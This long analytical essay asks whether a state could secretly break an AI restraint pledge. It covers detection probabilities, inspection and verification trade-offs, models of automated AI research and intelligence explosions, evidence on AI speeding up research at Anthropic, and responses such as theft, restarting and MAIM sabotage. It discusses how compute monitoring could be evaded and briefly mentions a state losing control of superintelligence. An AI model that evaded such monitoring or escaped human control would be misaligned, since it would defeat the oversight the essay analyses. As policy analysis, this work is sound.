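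The plan assumes that some cheating will succeed. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used it to build the most dangerous military AI it could, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. An interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99% of the relevant computing power in large data centres that states could declare.

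This estimate rests on the difference in computing power. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research. The cheating party can read the published research, but doing so doesn't give it more chips.

In absolute terms, though, 1.5% of the world's chips is a lot. The current stock is around 20 million H100-equivalents, so 1.5% would be 300,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Such a project looks weak in *AI 2040* because the open projects keep advancing with nearly all of the world's chips. If both states had instead agreed to freeze their AI, a small secret project would be competing with a rival that had stopped advancing. The plan's figure is therefore reassuring for a pledge to advance slowly together, but much less so for a pledge to stop.

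It also depends on good inspections and on how quickly a small project could improve itself, which is a separate dispute. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about an eighth of the world's computing power, so to hide 1.5% of the world's chips, it would have to hide about 12% of its own supply.

### The odds of staying hidden

Suppose a secret project has a 10% chance of detection each month. It has a 90% chance of surviving the first month, and its chance of surviving a year is 0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.28. Its chance of surviving two years is 0.08. Small changes in the monthly rate make a large difference:

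| Chance of detection each month | Still hidden after 12 months | Still hidden after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.005 |

Nobody knows the rate of discovery, and it probably changes over time. A site is conspicuous during construction but may run unnoticed for years once finished. If the risk of discovery were 20% a month during six months of building and 3% a month afterwards, the project would have a 15% chance of staying secret for two years. If it were still secret when construction ended, its chance of staying so for another eighteen months would be 58%. The risk might then rise again as the project grew or the state began to use the AI it had built.

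Uncertainty about the detection rate also favours the cheating state. Suppose the complying state's intelligence service has either penetrated the rival's AI programme, with an 18% chance of detecting the secret project each month, or missed it almost entirely, with a 2% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, the average monthly chance is still 10%, but the project's chance of going undetected for two years is 0.31, compared with 0.08 if the monthly chance were known to be 10%. Finding nothing for two years would be weak evidence that no project existed, because a service with poor sources would usually find nothing even if there were one.

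Detection also takes time. An analyst may notice an unexplained power line in March, but the government may not be convinced until September. It then has to decide whether to reveal its evidence and risk exposing the source.

### Past errors in both directions

In July 1949, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, ending the American monopoly. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the test five days later, yet a CIA estimate issued on 20 September still gave the old dates. The agencies had badly misjudged the secret work, but the explosion left detectable evidence, whereas a newly trained AI model produces no such signal.

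A few years later they made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet strength. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American forecasts ran as high as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the United States had been ahead all along. A similar error could lead an honest state to abandon an AI pledge because of a rival's lead that did not exist.

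The Soviet biological weapons programme is a closer precedent for secretly breaking an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. Western governments grew suspicious after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not grasp the programme's scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. So a large staff does not guarantee an early leak, at least in a closed society. However, the treaty had no inspectors, and producing biological weapons takes far less equipment and electricity than developing frontier AI.

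### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Inspections would raise the monthly chance of detection, but both states would have to accept them. Daley begins with a failed attempt to agree on inspections in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they agreed on left out underground tests, which needed inspections most.

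Daley worries that monitoring designed to catch cheating can also help spies. To check whether a data centre has broken a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips it has, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Better analysis, including by AI, can extract more secrets from the same records. The inspected state therefore offers less access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter checks. Daley concludes that technically stronger monitoring can make a deal harder to reach.

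IFP is more hopeful. It argues that better technology would let states verify narrow limits on dangerous work without blocking everything else, whereas an agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It suggests devices that record a data centre's power use without revealing its work, and spot checks that rerun a small sample of computations. But it admits that none of these methods is mature and that barely 50 people in the world work on the technical problems. They would cover only known sites, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to track large stocks of chips much as they track nuclear material, using satellites, infrared sensors, spies and supply-chain records.

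Daley and IFP may both be right, but about different secrets. Counting the chips in a data center reveals fairly little beyond their number, so states might accept it as a way to find hidden facilities. To find a hidden capability in a known laboratory, inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing, which is what both governments most want to protect. Daley proposes "filterability", which means the inspected state can confirm that inspectors learned whether it complied and as little else as possible. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

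Monitoring also has to be fast. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the cheat has finished and copied the model, they have "information, not a warning". He wants continuous checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. Speed matters even more if the response is to destroy the cheat's data centres, as *AI 2040* proposes. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, lists quick and reliable detection as the first challenge for threatening such an attack.

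With a 10% chance of detection each month, a three-month training run would have a 73% chance of going undetected. But one forbidden model may not be enough for a decisive advantage. If the cheating state needed four such runs, each building on the last, it would have a 28% chance of finishing them all undetected, and if it were caught after the first or second, the other state might still have time to act.

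## Whether automated AI research would make a hidden lead grow

A project that runs undetected for a year would normally gain a year's worth of extra progress. The argument against restraint depends on a larger lead than that. It assumes that AI systems take over the research and that better systems then do better research, so the cheating state speeds up while the complying state keeps to its limit.

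### How large the first lead would be

A state that cheats gains only what the complying state gives up, so it gains little by breaking a mild pledge. In late November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay a training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, added the delay to its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The company's research continues during the six weeks, so the later run can use better methods.

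Stricter limits cost more. Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to develop its successors. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. The group's estimates for the four measures are:

| What developers give up | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
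| Six weeks before one training run | 2–3 days |
| 14 days before each new model may do AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 days before each new model may do AI research | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| All but 15% of computing power, for research on capabilities | About a year |

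These are rough figures from one group's model, and the waiting-period estimates are medians of wide distributions, but they give an idea of what a state could gain by cheating. If two states promised the six-week delay and one secretly ignored it, that state would be a few days ahead, whereas secretly ignoring a 15% cap might put it a year ahead. The waiting periods delay the second milestone more than the first because every new model has to wait, and the lost time adds up.

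Under a complete freeze, by contrast, the complying state makes no progress, so the cheating state extends its lead for as long as it can keep working in secret, even if its research never speeds up.

### The same months can be worth more

A six-month time lead gives a capability lead that depends on how fast AI is improving. If effective compute doubles every *d* months, a state that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times as much of it as its rival. For a lead of six months:

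- if effective compute doubles every six months, the leader has 2 times as much
- if it doubles every three months, the leader has 4 times as much
- if it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much

At the slowest of these rates, a 64-fold increase would take three years. A six-month lead at the fastest rate is therefore equivalent to a three-year lead at the slowest.

Effective compute is only a rough guide to ability. A model trained with 64 times as much might be far better at finding flaws in software but hardly better at predicting what a foreign leader will do. The calculation also takes the rate of progress as given, and the lead would grow by itself only if automated research raised that rate.

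### When research speeds itself up

Suppose a state has a fixed stock of chips and can improve only its software. Let *S* be the efficiency of the software and *R* all the research done so far. A simple model links them by

*S* = *R*^*r*

where *r* measures how much research pays off. If *r* is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles efficiency. If *r* is lower, efficiency less than doubles.

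Now suppose AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *S*. To double *S*, the state must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI does that research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

With *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the previous one, but the AI works only twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.19 times as long and progress slows down. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. The threshold between slowing down and speeding up is *r* = 1.

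The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 19 months | 98 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.4 months | 25 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 5 days | 13 months |

When *r* is 1.2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 37 months. Software cannot improve forever on the same chips, so the formula must fail at some point. An intelligence explosion could still improve software a great deal before reaching that limit.

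Whether a lead grows or shrinks also depends on *r*. With low returns to research, a lead loses most of its value even if it is kept perfectly secret. If a rival starts on the same path six months after the leader, the leader's software is almost three times as efficient as the rival's at that point, whether *r* is 0.8 or 1.2. By the time the leader has finished ten doublings, its advantage has grown to about 12 times if *r* is 1.2 but shrunk to about 1.2 times if *r* is 0.8, although the rival is still six months behind in both cases.

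### Estimates of *r*

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research resources. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such estimates for several kinds of software and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far a software intelligence explosion might go in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Their central estimate of *r* was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time. The range for *r* extends well below the threshold, so they can't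 rule out that progress would slow down instead.

The historical data may also make *r* look too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Companies have been increasing the size of their runs for years, so part of what they count as algorithmic progress comes from having more chips. A state with a fixed number of chips would not get that part of the progress.

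Davidson works through how a company might measure its progress. Suppose it trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. But if the company tested the new methods in a training run of the size it used in 2025, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. Because *r* depends on the growth rate, which is the logarithm of the gain, using the smaller figure would reduce an estimate of *r* from 1.2 to about 0.9.

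That would turn an explosion into a slowdown, but the numbers are made up. Davidson thinks the real correction is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before the size of their runs has changed much. He wants them to publish the data that would show how large the correction is.

The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical of the whole idea. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks and physical limits slow growth, and that intelligence may rise much more slowly than the resources behind it. He points out, for example, that by the 2010s the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate.

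The example supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but the effect isn't strong enough to rule out an explosion. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. Measured this way, *r* for chips was well above 1 even though each step took more work than the last. Davidson's models already include such diminishing returns, since *r* measures them. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the simple model has only one input.

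### Too few chips for the experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and much less to the final training of the models it released. If a laboratory gained a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

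In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster AI researchers would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which researchers can't speed up directly, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that research output is the square root of labour times experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries would also run out sooner, so researchers might need to work ten times as fast to sustain the new pace for several months.

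Her assumption also raises the threshold for an explosion. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the AI's labour but raises research output only by the square root of 2. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, this factor is 1.26, so progress slows. It would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

But better algorithms can reduce the computation each experiment needs. If training a model of a given quality takes half as many operations, the same chips can train twice as many such models. When the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to efficiency, the threshold returns to 1. The objection is that researchers often need to know whether an idea works at the size of the latest model, and a full-size test does not require less computation when a laboratory uses its efficiency gains to make the latest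 model better.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can substitute for compute. In their basic model the two were substitutes, so a laboratory with more researchers could manage with fewer chips. When they adjusted for the growing size of frontier models, the two became complements, so a shortage of chips would hold research back however many researchers there were. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to say which model is right, and none of the four had anything like a million AI researchers.

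The more recent *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments. Each model gets a fixed research problem, designs an experiment, sends it to a separate coding agent to run, and uses the results to plan the next one. It has to stop after using an H100 chip for 40 hours or after 120 hours in total. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight problems, with 24 experts in all, and the best human attempt at each problem is the baseline.

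The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. A project short of chips would benefit directly, because AI that wastes fewer experiments can make up for running fewer.

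Sherburn found no change in the trend for the quality of the models' final solutions, with a doubling every 14.6 months. So the models have recently become much quicker at reaching results that experts could also reach, but their best results have not improved with a similar jump. The test's forty hours on one chip is also tiny compared with a frontier training run, and the models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

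### Evidence from inside Anthropic

For years, the debate about automated AI research relied on economic models and old data. In 2026 Anthropic began to release figures on its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reported how much of the company's AI research Claude models performed. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated each task on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

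In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervised. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

The change over six months is large, but these shares don't directly measure how much faster the research went. If Claude had done the 26% of the work it led instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, the research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helped with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks it led were the least important. A further limitation is that Anthropic used its own model to rate Claude.

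In an earlier internal test of research judgment, Anthropic measured whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Unlike outside testers, METR could include scores for models that Anthropic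 had not released.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

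METR's estimate depended heavily on how it analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. Most of the tests had clear answers, so progress may have been slower on messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deleted passages include the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the analysis that bears most directly on whether a hidden lead would keep growing.

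Cotra estimated that researchers would need to work about ten times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, a gain of around twelve times from using internal models. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the deleted evidence. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, so the agreement between the two numbers is weaker support than it looks.

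The speed-up may also have a cause other than AI automating research. In late 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, around the time the company introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained by trial and error to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts that began that year, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one arriving later. If AI were now driving progress across the industry, the frontier should have sped up a second time, to four times its pace before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

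METR acknowledges that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI accounts for most of the speed now. Its reasons for that claim are among the deleted passages, and the public data fit either explanation. If nostalgebraist is right, the speed-up came from a single new training method and may not continue.

### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

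They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Several methods gave similar dates. When the forecasters extended the recent trend in research judgment, they got July or September 2027. The trend in Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations from their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, because the effect had then grown less abruptly.

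The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and most simply extend a trend. The forecasters say they are unsure why their earlier model was so wrong. Its estimate of the present was far enough off that its forecasts could be too high or too low. Still, they had expected AI to help less than METR now thinks it does, which should worry anyone who had assumed that automated research was decades away.

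None of this evidence measures *r* at a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its progress sped up, even if faster growth in computing power didn't cause the speedup. The evidence supports the claim that AI already speeds up research at a well-supplied company, but it doesn't show whether AI would do the same in a sealed building that receives no new chips.

### What a small hidden project would get

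Kaplan reported that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If better algorithms matter more than enormous training runs, a state might make good progress with the modest number of chips it could hide.

But Anthropic used a very large stock of chips to find its ideas. A hidden project would have to copy those ideas or find new ones with fewer experiments and fewer automated researchers, since both need chips.

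In the simple model, whether progress speeds up depends only on *r*, but the number of chips affects how long each doubling takes. Suppose a leading company needs four months for the first doubling, and a hidden project with a tenth of its chips does research a tenth as fast and so needs 40 months. With *r* = 1.2, ten doublings take the company about two years and the project about 21 years. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a large company's AI agents duplicate some of each other's work. However, algorithms that help most in large training runs would widen the difference, since the hidden project could not make full use of them.

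Even people who expect full automation treat computing power as the limit. Anthropic has described a future in which AI improves itself without human help, and The Decoder reports that only computing power would limit the pace in that scenario. Larsen and Dean's cap relies on the same idea. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable, so a 15% cap would cut that share by about three quarters.

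A secret site with a small fraction of a leading company's chips would therefore probably improve much more slowly than Anthropic did in 2026. Like the covert project in *AI 2040*, it might fall further behind a rival that kept advancing with far more chips, even if *r* were above 1. It could still pull ahead of a rival that had stopped advancing.

A well-known laboratory that cheated would not have this handicap, and could get the full benefit of automated research from the chips it already had. A rule that limited only new data centres would not cover this, but a cap on research computing would.

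### Would a lead of months be enough?

Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and argued that a lead of only months could then be decisive. Whether such a lead would win a war depends on weapons and the enemy's ability to retaliate, but his claim about the pace of research can be compared with what has happened since.

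At the pace Aschenbrenner forecast, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden thought it more likely than not that AI research would go faster than three years of progress in one year. At exactly that pace, the lead would be worth 18 months. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in late 2026, it is worth about one year. Aschenbrenner was right that AI would soon speed up AI research noticeably. The much larger acceleration he described has not happened yet, but it could come in 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right.

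So far, faster progress has not produced a lasting lead either. When OpenAI doubled its pace in 2024, it overtook its competitors and dominated the frontier for a time. About a year later, Anthropic also sped up and overtook OpenAI. But both companies were free to race, and many of the methods behind OpenAI's success soon became widely known. A state that had promised to hold back would have to discover that it was behind before it could start to respond.

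## What the state left behind could do

A state that learns it has been cheated still has its own chips and engineers. It can copy the rival's AI, steal it, restart the work it gave up, or try to destroy the rival's project. The argument against restraint holds only if all of these fail or come too late.

### Copying

Followers usually catch up cheaply because they can learn so much from the leaders' work. Companies publish research, engineers change jobs, and some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Even if the weights are private, competitors who can pay to use the model can ask it many thousands of questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models.

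American leads over China have been short. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to at least the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (range 4 to 14). CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in hacking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, were only four to seven months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months. About eight months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026, though some tests would give half that.

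The gap varies a lot between skills. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model had reset the race overnight. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The cyberattack result would probably matter more in a conflict.

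A small difference in score can also mean a lag of months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low gap of around 3% in October. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed private ones by 8 points in 2026, on an index where leading models score 150 or more. That gap of about 5% amounts to four months.

All these figures come from an open race. A project kept inside a hidden site has no customers and publishes nothing, so its rival cannot train on the model's answers until the cheating state starts to sell or publish what it has made. If distillation has helped to keep China close behind, China would take longer than eight months to match an American model it could not query, and the same would be true of an American company trying to match a secret Chinese one.

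### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without having to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the think tank RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers a laboratory could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
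| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations |

A model that could decide which country dominates the other would be a top-priority target, so only SL5 would protect it.

Commercial laboratories appear to fall well short of that. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) called security at most of them "remarkably lax" and thought a well-resourced state could obtain their information, which would put them below SL4. The security standard Anthropic adopted in May 2025 explicitly excluded state programmes aimed specifically at the company. Laboratories may have improved since then, but in 2026 IFP was still urging American ones to strengthen their security.

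A secret military project would be a harder target. It could keep its computers off the internet, search its staff at the door and employ far fewer people than a company does. China might also protect such a project more easily than the United States could, since the Chinese government can watch its citizens more closely.

The Soviet theft of American nuclear secrets is the best-documented precedent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that fewer than 0.1% of the people on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, were Soviet spies. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviet Union copied for its first test in 1949. The design was especially valuable because the Western allies had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore, and the Soviet Union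 could build a plutonium bomb using the poorer ore it had.

The historian David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By that estimate, spying saved them two or three years and shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he agrees that it removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an informed guess, but it seems more plausible than no saving at all, because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

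Even with plans for the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union needed four years, its own reactors and some of the world's best physicists to build one. Stolen AI weights, by contrast, are a finished product. A state that stole them would still need chips to run them, but it would have those if it had kept its data centres.

Skill is harder to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that spies can't easily steal research taste, the sense of which problems are worth pursuing, which students pick up from good supervisors. That used to be a strong reason to think stolen AI would not help a laggard for long. That reason is weaker now that models are getting good at choosing experiments, because whoever steals such a model also gets some of its taste.

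A stolen model stops improving unless the thief continues the research. Suppose it takes three months to smuggle the weights out, test them and put them to work. If the leader's effective compute doubles every six months, the leader's model will by then have about 1.4 times the effective compute of the stolen one. If it doubles every month, the gap will be 8 times, and the thief would have to steal repeatedly to keep up.

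A state normally has to know where to look before it can steal a secret, but sometimes an insider offers it. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to spy. He said he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference. An engineer in a secret AI project might have the same worry about their own government, and could reveal the project and hand over the model on the same day.

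### Starting again

A state that paused by choice is much better placed than one that never had the technology, because it keeps its chips, its staff and any models its companies had finished but not released. It may also have continued whatever research the pledge allowed. Restarting would be much slower if the pledge required both states to scrap their chips, or if the pause lasted so long that the engineers found other careers.

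Suppose China cheats, and its hidden project needs 30 months to give it a decisive advantage over the United States, which has frozen its AI at the level from which China started. The United States discovers the project in month 12, takes two months to decide what to do, and spends three more taking chips back from commercial customers and reassembling its teams, so it restarts AI development in month 17.

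By then China is 17 months of work ahead, but the United States can use all its chips openly. If that lets it work three times as fast as the hidden project, it closes the gap by two months of work every month and catches up after eight and a half months, in the middle of month 26. China needed until month 30, so the United States discovered the project in time.

More generally, if the United States discovers the project in month *t* and then works *s* times as fast as the project, it catches up in month (*t* + 5) × *s*/(*s* − 1). The table shows the latest month in which it can discover the project and still catch up by month 30.

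| American speed compared with the hidden project | Latest useful month of discovery |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5 |
| 2 times | 10 |
| 3 times | 15 |
| 10 times | 22 |

The United States could catch up with a hidden Chinese project only by working faster than it. If the roles were reversed, China could easily find itself unable to do so. American companies have far more chips, and if one of them secretly put most of its computing power into the forbidden work, China might not be able to go any faster even with all of its own computing power. It could outpace the secret American project only if that project were small.

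The complying state may not need to catch up fully, so the example is too strict on that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that a state only slightly behind could probably still defend itself. But the example is too generous in assuming that the hidden project works at a steady pace.

People who expect an intelligence explosion think this second problem is the crucial one. Leaks and imitation are limited by how fast people can work. Recruiting a spy takes months, and a new engineer may need a year to become fully productive. If AI does the leader's research, the leader might make several years of progress while its rival is still recruiting and training people. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI systems help to make smarter ones.

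In the example, suppose the hidden project's AI becomes good enough in month 12 to double the pace of its research. The remaining 18 months of work take nine, so China is ready in month 21. If the United States discovers the project in month 12 and restarts in month 17, by month 21 it has only reached the level at which China's speed-up began. It would get the same speed-up at that level, but to catch up by month 21 it would have had to discover the project by month 9, instead of by month 15 as in the case without a speed-up. A tenfold increase in pace would have left the United States even less time.

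Resuming therefore works well against a small hidden site whose research speeds up slowly, but poorly against a large laboratory that automates its research. In either case, it cannot help until the complying state knows that it needs to resume.

### Sabotage and attack

The complying state could also try to slow its rival down. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the great powers would do this anyway. They called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. The reasoning goes like this:

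1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rival states therefore regard an attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, and spy on one another's AI projects.
3. A state that sees a rival getting close sabotages the project. It might begin with hacking and covert damage, then attack the data centres themselves if that failed.
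4. Each government expects this response, so none of them makes a bid for dominance.

Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before the rival can gain an advantage from it. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM therefore doesn't depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who was responsible. They think AI projects are easy targets because frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and because the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

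That is true of the largest sites, but less so of small ones. A state that expected an attack might well put 30,000 chips under a mountain, which would be enough to train a frontier model in a few months.

Critics also doubt that governments would know when to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, the nuclear attack itself. AI improves in small steps, and no single step obviously justifies bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for AI, a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation without human help, but argue that deterrence can also work with vague lines. They note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive an attack would have to be.

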